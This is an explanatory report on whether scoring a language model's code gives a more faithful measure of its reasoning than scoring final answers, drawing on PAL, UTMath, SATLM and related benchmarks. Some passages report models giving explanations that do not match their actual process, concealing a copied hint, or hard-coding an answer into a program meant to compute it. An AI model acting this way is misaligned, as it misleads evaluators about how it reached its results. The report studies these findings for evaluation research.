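# Whether requiring code output makes evaluation of language-model reasoning more faithful than scoring final answers

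## The two ways of scoring and what "faithful" means

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To measure how well they reason about new problems in mathematics, logic or scheduling, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring responses. In mathematics, a script usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Another method is to ask the model for a computer program, run the program and score the result.

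Researchers disagree about whether scoring code or scoring final answers better shows how a model reasons. Supporters of code argue that a program shows the method, is hard to guess and leaves the arithmetic to the computer that runs it. Critics reply that requiring code changes the task by testing programming as well as reasoning, and that a model can work out the answer some other way and write the program afterwards. "Faithful" also has two meanings in this debate, which adds to the confusion.

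### One problem, marked two ways

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses a word problem about a bakery as an example. The bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store, so it has 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74 loaves left.

The model in their illustration first answers in prose. It correctly adds the two sales to get 132, but then subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them and ends on 62. Final-answer scoring compares only that last number with the answer key, which is 74, so the response is marked wrong and the correct addition earns no credit. A response that reached 74 through muddled reasoning or a lucky guess would earn full marks.

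Code-output scoring means asking the model for a program, running it and marking what it returns. In Python, a common programming language, a correct response could look like this:

```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold + returned)
```

The program prints 74 and is marked correct. A model that mistakenly treated returned loaves as reducing the stock would put a minus sign before `returned`, and its program would print 62. Running code would not have corrected the prose answer, because 200 − 132 − 6 does equal 62 and the mistake was in the model's plan.

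GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps each, is the classic case of final-answer scoring. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had models write out full solutions but checked only whether the final answer was correct, and they acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The practice is nonetheless widespread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a reference, and 40.7% relied on it alone.

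Running code is just as common, but mostly for scoring programming problems. *Towards Unbiased On-Policy Distillation for Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses both rules, as is typical of current research. On four mathematics benchmarks, a script extracts the boxed final answer and compares it with the reference. On two programming benchmarks, the code has to pass every test when run. The dispute is over whether problems that are not about programming should also be scored by running code.

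The two rules differ in what they score, and neither determines whether the model reasons first. The text a model writes before its answer or program is its reasoning trace, which may run to pages even under final-answer scoring. This text affects the result. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give the answer with no intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Models also sometimes reason when asked not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 models for the final answer alone. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 63% of those long replies contained a genuine reasoning step. The current flagship models of three leading developers reject requests with reasoning switched off.

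### Three kinds of code task

"Asking for code" covers at least three different tasks, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

The four-line bakery program is a program for one instance, meaning one version of a problem with its particular numbers or facts filled in. It takes no input and prints one value, which the script compares with the key. The mark therefore still depends on a single number, and the single line `print(74)` would earn it too. That line contains a hard-coded answer, a result that the model wrote in as a constant instead of having the program compute it.

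A general program has to solve every instance of the problem:

```python
def loaves_left(baked, morning, afternoon, returned):
    return baked - morning - afternoon + returned
```

To score a program, the evaluator runs it on many inputs. Software developers call each input, together with its known correct output, a unit test. One unit test for the bakery might be the original numbers with the output 74; another might be 120 loaves baked, 60 sold in the morning, 60 sold in the afternoon and 5 returned, with the output 5. A program with the wrong sign for returned loaves would fail the second test, because it would output −5, but it would pass any test with no returns. A program that always outputs 74 fails any test with a different correct output. A lookup table, which is a stored list of input-output pairs, fails on any input outside the list.

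Unit tests were first used in language-model evaluation to grade programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Earlier work had often graded a program by how closely its text resembled a model solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs can do the same job, so a grader should check whether the program works.

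Their paper is also the usual reference for pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with its first submission. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generate n programs for each problem, count the number c that pass all its tests, and compute the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the n would pass:

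pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that all k draws are failures. The final score is the average over the problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem where 150 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.75. The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the model in the paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, where one passing sample was enough to solve a problem.

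The same statistic can be used for final answers, with "matches the key" in place of "passes all tests", and it has the same limits. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that pass@1 does not show whether a model's intermediate reasoning is valid.

In the remaining kind of task the model writes no procedure at all. It states conditions, or constraints, and hands them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them. Z3 is the solver that most often appears in this literature. The bakery problem in Z3's Python form reads:

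```python
from z3 import Int, Solver
left = Int('left')
s = Solver()
s.add(left + 93 + 39 == 200 + 6)
s.check()
print(s.model()[left])
```

The `s.add` line sets the loaves left plus the loaves sold equal to the loaves baked plus the loaves returned. Z3 finds that `left` must be 74, even though the code doesn't specify what to subtract from what. *SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which had models write such constraints, gives a smaller example in which the solver takes x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 and finds x = 2 and y = 1.

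A solver can also fail to return an answer. If two conditions contradict each other, such as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, Z3 reports that no solution exists. If several solutions fit, a further check can expose the ambiguity. Ye and colleagues treat both outcomes as signs that the model misread the problem, which an ordinary Python run would not reveal. Z3 may also return "unknown", or an error if it cannot parse the input, as *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes.

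Ye and colleagues divide problem-solving into three stages: parsing turns the words into a precise statement of the problem, planning finds a sequence of steps to the answer, and execution carries out those steps. A model that answers in prose does all three. A model that writes an ordinary program parses and plans, and the computer executes. A model that writes constraints only parses, and a solver does the rest. A high score on a constraint task is therefore evidence that the model can translate a problem accurately, but only weak evidence that it could have found the solution itself.

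The bakery problem is too easy to show how much this can matter, because its plan adds little to its statement. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheduling problem that separates the two better. The task is to find the earliest one-hour meeting between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. when 9 to 10 is unavailable. The Python version tests the possible starting hours in order and stops at the first free one, 10 a.m., so whoever wrote it, human or machine, had to devise the search. The Z3 version declares the starting hour as an unknown, lists the conditions on it and has the solver find the smallest value that meets them.

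Amonkar and colleagues call a model in either role a formalizer because it translates the problem into a program or a set of constraints and leaves the search to a computer. A meeting or trip problem can have several good solutions, so on their three scheduling tasks they accept any plan that satisfies all the conditions in the problem, instead of requiring a match with an answer key. A model can still take shortcuts. In one of their examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked out a travel itinerary in its reasoning trace and then wrote it into the program as a constant, with no constraints and no search.

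### From better answers to a measuring instrument

Researchers first had language models write code to help them solve problems, not to test them more strictly. In November 2022, two groups independently published nearly the same method. Gao and colleagues called theirs Program-aided Language Models, or PAL, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) presented theirs in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its steps in prose before answering, and both argued that models were good at breaking a problem into steps but bad at arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* notes that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through 50 additions without a mistake. Both groups therefore had the model write its steps as Python and let the computer calculate.

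Having the model write programs improved accuracy, most of all when the numbers were large. Using Codex, Gao and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% with prose steps to 72.0% with programs. They then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, and accuracy fell to about 23% with prose and about 61% with programs. In 16 of the 25 pairs of prose responses they inspected, the model wrote almost identical steps for the small and the large numbers, so most of those failures look like arithmetic errors.

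Arithmetic may not fully explain the gap, though. When Chen and colleagues gave the prose method an external calculator, Codex's score on GSM8K rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs scored 71.6%. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the calculator's results had to replace numbers in the text. That is plausible, but writing a program may also have helped the model to plan.

Both groups still scored the final answer by comparing the program's printed result with the same answer key, after rounding it in the Program of Thoughts experiments. Writing a program also didn't guarantee that the reasoning was in the code. Without worked examples to imitate, models sometimes put their reasoning into comments, which Python ignores, so Chen and colleagues made the comment symbol less likely in the model's output. Later work used code to measure reasoning. For instance, *UTMath* (Yang,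 Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked models for general programs and ran them on unit tests.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

When people call an evaluation faithful, they may mean that its scores deserve belief. This report calls that score validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the reasoning ability the test is meant to measure. It is a case of what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is something like intelligence or reasoning that, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure directly the way one measures height. The evidence for validity therefore has to be indirect. For example, scores on two mathematics tests should agree more closely with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz.

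Bean and colleagues analyze GSM8K in these terms. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Validity can fail at any link between the three. A model may lose marks because the test requires an awkward output format, or gain them because the problem was in its training data.

The other meaning, explanation faithfulness, is the degree to which a written account matches the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give a much-quoted definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) repeats it, calling for an account that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as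 a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. An account can read well and still be false. By 2023, the prospect of a true one was appealing enough that one program-based method was named Faithful Chain-of-Thought.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements. The written steps must be causally relevant, so that altering a step can alter the answer. The answer must depend on the steps. The account must be complete, disclosing every cause that mattered. The reasoning must also be sound by the standards of logic or of the field. The paper gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm, where the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may apply Pythagoras' theorem correctly but copy 32 from the hint without mentioning it, in which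 case the written steps are not the reason for its answer.

Soundness fits awkwardly in that list, because Barez and colleagues call all four requirements jointly necessary but also remark that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. The remark is the better guide for judging whether an account is true. A model that mistakenly subtracts the returned loaves, and writes that it subtracted them, has described its reasoning faithfully.

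A test can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit. Together they produce the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. If the model adds other pairs of numbers as reliably, a final-answer test measures its ability to add well, even though its explanation is wrong.

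In the reverse case, a model might solve the bakery problem exactly as its written steps describe, with the right plan, but get the last sum wrong and answer 84. Its explanation is faithful because it shows what the model did, including the error. The model scores zero, which is misleading if the test is meant to measure reasoning rather than arithmetic. Having Python do the sum would correct the score but wouldn't make the explanation more faithful.

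Programs complicate the second meaning because a program both describes a method and carries it out. When Python runs the four bakery lines, they produce the printed 74. But the model may have found 74 another way in its trace and written the lines afterwards. In that case, the lines describe how the computer got the number but not how the model did.

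## The case for requiring code

Supporters of code-output scoring mostly argue that one correct number is weak evidence of a sound method. The fullest attempt to address this problem is the UTMath benchmark by Yang and colleagues. To illustrate the problem, they asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, how many different isosceles triangles with whole-number sides have a perimeter of 10. It correctly answered 2. When they changed the perimeter to 10,000, it answered 2,500 instead of 2,499.

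GPT-4o probably counted a flat triangle as valid. If the perimeter is n and each equal side has length a, the base is n − 2a. The base must be longer than zero and shorter than the two equal sides together, so a must lie strictly between n/4 and n/2. For a perimeter of 10, a can be 3 or 4. For 10,000, it can be any whole number from 2,501 to 4,999, which is 2,499 values. Including a = 2,500 gives GPT-4o's answer, but the base is then 5,000, the same as the two equal sides together, so the triangle is flat. Testing a perimeter of 10 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 10/4 is not a whole number and the flat case doesn't arise.

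A program has to settle the flat case one way or the other:

```python
def isosceles(n):
    return sum(1 for a in range(1, n) if 0 < n - 2*a < 2*a)
```

If the last `<` were `<=`, the function would still return 2 for a perimeter of 10. For a perimeter of 8 it would return 2 instead of 1, and a unit test with that input would catch the error.

Supporters generalize from cases like this in three steps. First, a general program commits the model to one method for all instances, whereas a model that answers in prose may use a different method each time. Second, running the program on many inputs tests that method, including on edge cases where a nearly correct rule fails. Third, because the computer does the arithmetic, a model with the right method doesn't lose marks for a mistake in a long sum. Yang and colleagues conclude that a solution that passes every test reflects "reliable and consistent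 reasoning".

The argument for requiring code is strongest on generality, because a rule that holds for dozens of varied inputs is much less likely to be a fluke than one right answer. But the triangle program leaves much of the work to the computer. It tries every possible side length, so whoever wrote it didn't have to discover that the answer depends on n/4 and n/2.

### Taking calculation out of the test

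The claim about arithmetic is older than UTMath and has more evidence behind it. Gao and colleagues tested whether their method's gains came from writing code or from running it. They had Codex write a program and then state the output without running it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. That comparison exaggerates the effect of arithmetic slips, though, because a model that answers in prose works out each result as it goes. Running the programs beat Codex's prose answers by only about 6 points.

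Stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips on small numbers but still gain from writing programs when the numbers are large. Chen and colleagues, who developed Program of Thoughts prompting, found that programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances.

More recent models benefit too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models the same problems with and without a sandbox, an isolated computer on which they could write and run code. With the sandbox, GPT-5's score on difficult mathematics rose from 87.8% to 97.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 89.8% to 97.7%, but the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. The gains didn't all come from arithmetic, since the sandbox also let models run numerical searches and simulations,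 install software and use the internet.

Cheng and colleagues still scored final answers, which each model saved to a file containing nothing else. This weakens the case for requiring code, because an evaluator who only wants to avoid penalizing arithmetic errors can give the model a computer and keep comparing answers with a key. Code-output scoring adds a general program and tests of that program.

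Researchers also disagree about whether calculation should be taken out at all. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates planning from execution, as Ye and colleagues do. It argues that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, which is also the supporters' point. But it treats execution over many steps as an important ability that models lack and that is worth measuring. A computer should handle the execution when a test measures planning, but not when it measures whether a model can complete a long task unaided.

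### A thousand integer sequences

UTMath takes its problems from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of whole-number sequences recorded by mathematicians, which had more than 370,000 entries in February 2024. Sequences suit the supporters' argument well because the rule for the nth term, a(n), is one problem with unlimited instances, and the terms listed in the encyclopedia can serve as unit tests. In one UTMath problem, a(n) is the number of ways to cut a convex polygon with n + 2 sides into triangles and quadrilaterals using diagonals that don't cross. The first three terms are 1, 3 and 10, and the twentieth is 2,177,832,612,120.

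Yang and colleagues applied 14 rules to the 23,238 sequences that the encyclopedia ranks as its principal ones and kept 1,053, or under 5%. Some rules were routine and removed finite sequences, sequences with terms longer than 18 digits, and entries that made sense only alongside other entries. To keep UTMath from becoming a programming test, the team also removed any entry whose description gave an explicit formula and had GPT-4o sort the rest by whether they required reasoning or only implementation. GPT-4o also rewrote terse descriptions, for instance to explain that σ(x) means the sum of the divisors of x, and people checked the results.

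The sorting was rough. It excluded the superfactorials, each the product of the first n factorials, because they need only implementation, but kept the sum of the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers, although that description specifies the computation just as fully.

A more serious problem is that the rules also removed difficult sequences. Yang and colleagues dropped entries with no program or formula, assuming they would be hard to program. They also dropped entries that the encyclopedia tags "hard", meaning that mathematicians can extend the sequence "only by new ideas, rather than more computation". This has a practical reason, since a sequence with few known terms offers few tests. But new ideas are a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. UTMath samples mathematics that someone has already managed to program, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model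 handles other mathematics.

The surviving problems have an average of 68 tests each. About 58 are early terms listed in the encyclopedia, and ten are much later terms that Yang and colleagues computed. A program has to pass all of them. OpenAI's o1-mini did best in their experiments, solving 32.57% of the problems, while o1-preview solved 27.16% and GPT-4o solved 26.93%. o1-mini solved 53% of the number theory problems but only 7% of those in geometry and topology.

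These scores are out of date. The final version of the paper appeared in November 2025, but its newest models date from 2024, and Yang and colleagues list no later ones on the project's leaderboard.

The closest thing to an update is a separate benchmark built from the same encyclopedia. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) chose 1,000 sequences, half tagged "easy" and half "hard", and later added results for models from 2025. They gave no credit for programs they judged to contain lookup tables. OpenAI's o3 got every tested term right for 68.4% of 250 recent easy sequences, GPT-5 for 56.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 54.8%. No model got above 4.4% on 250 recent hard ones.

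All of these models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ability. They are more useful as a warning about how sequences are selected, since keeping or dropping one database tag determines whether the same model looks competent or hopeless. Even the low scores are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how to compute some of the hard sequences efficiently. On the easy sequences, GPT-5 Pro, which spends more computation on each question than GPT-5, got every term right for only 32.8%. Weaker reasoning seems unlikely to explain that score.

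### Late terms and running time

A program that tries every possibility, like the triangle function above, will usually produce the early terms of a sequence in an instant. Yang and colleagues included ten late terms in each UTMath problem to separate such programs from ones that rest on a mathematical insight. Many encyclopedia entries include code in Mathematica, a commercial mathematics system, so the researchers ran that code for ten seconds per sequence and took the last ten terms it reached as hard cases. Producing these terms in effect requires some of the reasoning that the computer's speed makes unnecessary for the early ones.

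In every comparison that Yang and colleagues report, including the hard cases lowered the score. GPT-4o solved 34.95% of the problems when only the early terms counted and 26.93% when the late terms counted too, so nearly a quarter of its apparent solutions failed on the late terms. LLaMA-3.1-405B fell from 22.09% to 16.09% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 8.72% to 6.82%.

Two failures could produce this drop. A program may contain a rule that fits the early terms but fails later, which is the kind of error supporters want more tests to find, or it may contain a correct rule but run too slowly. Yang and colleagues don't divide the drop between the two, but they do break down GPT-4o's errors. Timeouts account for 96 of the 1,053 problems, or 9.12%, which is slightly more than the whole 8-point drop. Slowness could therefore explain much of the drop, although some of those programs may have stalled on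 early terms as well.

One of their examples shows a correct rule failing in this way. The task is to find the nth number whose binary form begins with at least two 1s and ends in 0. The sequence starts with 6, 12 and 14, which are 110, 1100 and 1110 in binary. GPT-4o's program checks the even numbers in order and counts the ones that fit. It would give the right answer for any n, given enough time. But one of the hard cases is the 4,194,303rd term, which the program reaches only after checking about 8.4 million numbers. Yang and colleagues report that the program exceeds their 50-second limit. A faster solution builds the nth number directly, using the fact that only the middle digits can vary.

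Finding that shortcut does take insight, but it is unclear whether running time measures insight in general. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that more efficient solutions generally "imply stronger reasoning capabilities". In the published version, they wrote only that such solutions often indicate stronger reasoning, and even that may overstate the link.

GPT-4o first computed the sum of the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers with a loop that adds the powers one by one. Under a different prompt, it expanded (2k − 1)⁴ and applied the standard formulas for sums of powers, which give the total in a few operations however large n is. Yang and colleagues attribute the formula to deeper reasoning, but it may equally be a memorized textbook solution. The tests wouldn't distinguish the two programs in any case, because the late terms for this problem are around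 the 64,000th and a loop of that length finishes in a fraction of a second.

Knowledge of programming also affects how fast a model's program runs. O'Malley and colleagues describe a sequence of prime numbers for which LLaMA-405B wrote a correct program that ran out of time, while o3's program stored the primes it had already found and reused them. They credit o3 with deeper algorithmic understanding, but storing results for reuse is also one of the first techniques programmers learn. They acknowledge that time limits can penalize correct but slow programs, although the limit mattered little in their tests. Increasing it from half a second to four seconds raised o3's average score on hard sequences from 26.2 to 29.7 and hardly changed its score on easy ones.

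Another weakness of UTMath's late terms is that their difficulty depends on the encyclopedia's Mathematica code. If a contributor wrote slow code, it computes few terms in ten seconds. In the examples that Yang and colleagues print, the late terms begin at the 1,882nd for one problem and the 63,647th for another, and for the binary problem they run past four million. How efficient a model's program has to be therefore varies from problem to problem for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Running times also aren't comparable across machines, so Yang and colleagues ran everything on one laptop and advise others to use the same processor.

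### Reason first, code second

Critics object that a test of this kind also measures programming, and Yang and colleagues ran into this problem. Models that had to reason and write code in a single reply lost marks because they coded poorly, and they tended to choose simple, slow algorithms. Yang and colleagues therefore split the task into two turns, a method they call Reasoning-to-Code of Thoughts. In the first turn, the model analyzes the problem and looks for the fastest solution, with an instruction not to implement it. In the second, it writes that solution as a Python function. Both prompts include the first few terms of the sequence as examples.

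They compared this with a one-turn prompt modeled on Program of Thoughts. The one-turn prompt also asks for the reasoning before the code and for the fastest solution, so the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. It tests whether a separate turn for reasoning helps. These are the pass@1 scores for six of the eleven models:

| Model | One turn (%) | Two turns (%) | Change (points) |
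|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.74 | 27.16 | +3.42 |
| o1-mini | 29.34 | 32.57 | +3.23 |
| GPT-4o | 25.53 | 26.93 | +1.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.58 | 19.11 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.48 | 22.17 | −1.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.68 | 6.82 | −4.86 |

Eight of the eleven models improved, but four of them gained less than a point, which is too little to draw conclusions from. The case for two turns looks stronger when models get five attempts at each problem. Eight of the nine models tested this way improved, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rising from 26.88% to 35.04%. GPT-3.5 Turbo again did not improve.

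Yang and colleagues suggest that some models did worse because efficient solutions are harder to get right. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit that explanation. On the problems it solved both ways, its programs' average running time fell from 5.42 to 5.06 seconds, but the share of problems it solved fell by two fifths. This is another reason not to treat speed as a sign of good reasoning. The problems and tests were the same throughout, so the model's score depended heavily on how the evaluators asked for the code.

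The two-turn method also assumes that the program carries out the reasoning that came before it. The fourth-power problem gives some reason for doubt. In its first turn, GPT-4o gives the sum of the first n fourth powers as

n(n + 1)(2n + 1)(3n² + 3n + 1) / 30

This formula is wrong, because it yields 1.4 instead of 1 for n = 1. The last bracket should end in − 1, as it does in the program GPT-4o wrote in the second turn. Unless the sign is a misprint in the paper, the model corrected its formula while coding, perhaps from memory. The unit tests check only the program, so they can't reveal the error in the written reasoning.

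### Swapping the reasoning and the code

Splitting the task also allowed one model to do the reasoning and another to write the code. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues had other models write code from GPT-4o's reasoning. The scores went up, and they concluded that GPT-4o reasons better. They also said that separating the two turns could eliminate the influence of coding.

That experiment supports a modest claim, that better reasoning leads to better programs. It doesn't show that coding has no influence, and it lacked the reverse swap, in which the other models keep their own reasoning and GPT-4o writes the code. In the published version, Yang and colleagues added that swap, with these results:

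| Model | Own reasoning, own code (%) | GPT-4o's reasoning, own code (%) | Own reasoning, GPT-4o's code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.1 | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 21.6 | 25.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.2 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.5 | 21.1 | 25.5 |

Using GPT-4o for the reasoning turn raised the four scores by an average of 3.25 points, and using it for the coding turn raised them by 3.45. This suggests that coding ability matters about as much as reasoning ability, even when the two turns are separated. The published paper accordingly claims only that the separation can mitigate differences in coding.

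The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics specialist. Using GPT-4o's reasoning hardly improved its score, but using GPT-4o's code raised it by 5 points. When each model wrote its own code, Qwen scored 6.4 points below GPT-4o's 26.9%. When GPT-4o wrote the code for both, the gap shrank to 1.4 points. Ranking the models' mathematical reasoning by the scores they got with their own code would therefore badly underrate Qwen.

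As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose having one fixed model write the code for every model under test. This would make comparisons fairer, but it wouldn't fully isolate the reasoning, because a capable coding model may repair a faulty plan, as GPT-4o seems to have repaired its own formula. Some of the gain from GPT-4o's coding may therefore come from its reasoning. To find out, someone would have to check whether each program follows the plan it was supposed to implement.

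The experiments also lack the comparison that matters most for choosing between the two ways of scoring, because every arm has the model write a program instead of simply stating the terms. The only evidence that scoring code improves on scoring final answers for these problems is therefore the general argument and the triangle example. A direct test would be easy to run on the early terms, whose median length is two digits. An evaluator could ask a model for the eighth term of a sequence, then ask it for a program, and see how often the two results agree. Few models could state the late terms unaided, since these run to as many as 712 digits. But the early terms would be enough to show how often a correct answer goes with a wrong general rule, and how often a model that can solve each instance fails to write the program.

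## The case for scoring final answers

Final answers are easy to mark. The 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, all have whole-number answers from 0 to 999. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains that a script can therefore mark them by exact match. If answers include fractions and square roots, the script must also recognize different ways of writing the same value, but it never has to run anything the model wrote.

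Running programs takes more care than scoring final answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, recently changed how it runs programs for SciCode, a set of scientific coding problems, so that slow but correct code would no longer count as a failure. A program can also fail because of a missing line, whatever its method. *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) reports that, on a task that involved tracking seven objects as they changed places, 233 of 250 programs by GPT-3.5 failed because they lacked a required line that stores the result.

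A script that extracts final answers can tolerate more variation in format. GSM-Symbolic varies the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems. Its script looks for the words "The final answer is" and, if they are missing, takes the last number in the response, according to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026).

Scoring answers also keeps programming skill out of the score, and a model that is better at mathematics isn't always better at programming. *AI in math*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the organization's mathematics index in September 2026. The same model scored 164 on the organization's software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. But the difference is small, and software engineering involves much more than writing a short function.

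Scoring final answers also works for questions that have no natural program. Writing a general program makes sense when many instances follow one rule, but many questions have only one instance. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote mathematics problems as code but considered tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension poor candidates for this.

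Scoring final answers doesn't work for every problem either. When the testing project MathArena built a benchmark from a February 2026 student tournament, it left out the problems that required a proof or a construction. But marking proofs has drawbacks too. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) contrasts FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred hard problems with checkable answers, with First Proof, whose batches contain only 10 problems because people have to check the proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) instead requires formal proofs, which a computer can check. It acknowledges that a model may find a correct argument and then fail to formalize it, which is much the same objection that critics raise against requiring code.

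Evaluators can also repair a weak answer test without redesigning it. The *Dataset Card for Omni-MATH-2* describes a manual revision of 4,428 mathematics problems. The revisers edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as non-standard, for instance because they required a proof, depended on an image or had no reference answer. A larger share of FrontierMath needed repair. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 others, together 42% of the benchmark. By then, however, evaluators had been using the faulty test for about a year and a half.

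### Many instances without code

The argument for code relies heavily on testing many instances, but an evaluator can do that without asking for code. Yang and colleagues did this in their own triangle example, where GPT-4o stated a number for each perimeter.

Several groups have built benchmarks on this principle. Srivastava and colleagues made Functional MATH from MATH, a set of competition problems. In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate new versions of GSM8K and MATH problems. *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a similar benchmark, RV-Bench.

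The number of instances and the form of the response are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

| | Model states an answer | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| **One instance** | GSM8K, MATH, AIME | PAL, FrontierMath |
| **Many instances** | Functional MATH, ReasonAgain, RV-Bench | HumanEval, UTMath |

FrontierMath is in the right-hand column only because models must submit a Python function. The function takes no input and only its return value is scored, so it can return a hard-coded answer.

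A comparison has to stay within one row to isolate the effect of writing code. Comparing GSM8K scores with UTMath scores, or a single triangle answer with a tested program, changes both the number of instances and the form of the response. The PAL experiments stayed within the top row by scoring prose and programs on the same GSM8K problems. But the computer did the arithmetic for the programs, so the gain didn't come from the form of the response alone.

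A comparison within the bottom row would do most to settle the dispute. The evaluator would ask a model to answer many instances of a problem, then ask it for a general program and test the program on the same instances. RV-Bench has good material for this because half of its 230 templates come from LeetCode, a website where people practice programming. Hong and colleagues turned these programming tasks into questions with numerical answers, such as how many ways there are to share 6 candies among 4 children if no child can have more than 2 (the answer is 10). An evaluator could give the same models the original tasks and see whether the two scores agree.

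### How to ask the same question again

To re-ask a problem, the evaluator turns it into a template, draws new values, computes the new correct answers and puts the new versions to the model. One of the MATH problems that Srivastava and colleagues converted asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other when the letters are randomly arranged. Simplified and reworded, their template looks like this:

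```python
from fractions import Fraction

def problem(word):
    return (f"Someone shuffles the letters of {word}. "
            "How likely are the two E's to end up apart?")

def solution(word):
    return Fraction(len(word) - 2, len(word))
```

The solution treats the two E's as a block. In a word of n letters, the E's are together with probability 2/n and apart with probability (n − 2)/n, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN. A third function generates strings of 6 to 16 letters with exactly two E's. For a ten-letter string, the correct answer is 4/5.

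Writing the template takes judgment, because the evaluator has to decide what can vary, exclude values that make the problem impossible, and check that the same reasoning still works. These tests still use code, but the evaluator writes it instead of the model.

Srivastava and colleagues converted 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems by hand and generated three new versions of each. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. GPT-4 solved the original SIXTEEN problem but only one of its three new versions. They defined the "reasoning gap" as the percentage by which accuracy falls under this stricter rule, so a model that solves 50% of the original problems but only 20% under the stricter rule has a gap of 60%. The gaps for the leading models of the time ranged from 58% to 80%. They tested the models with simple prompts and expected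 better prompting to narrow the gaps.

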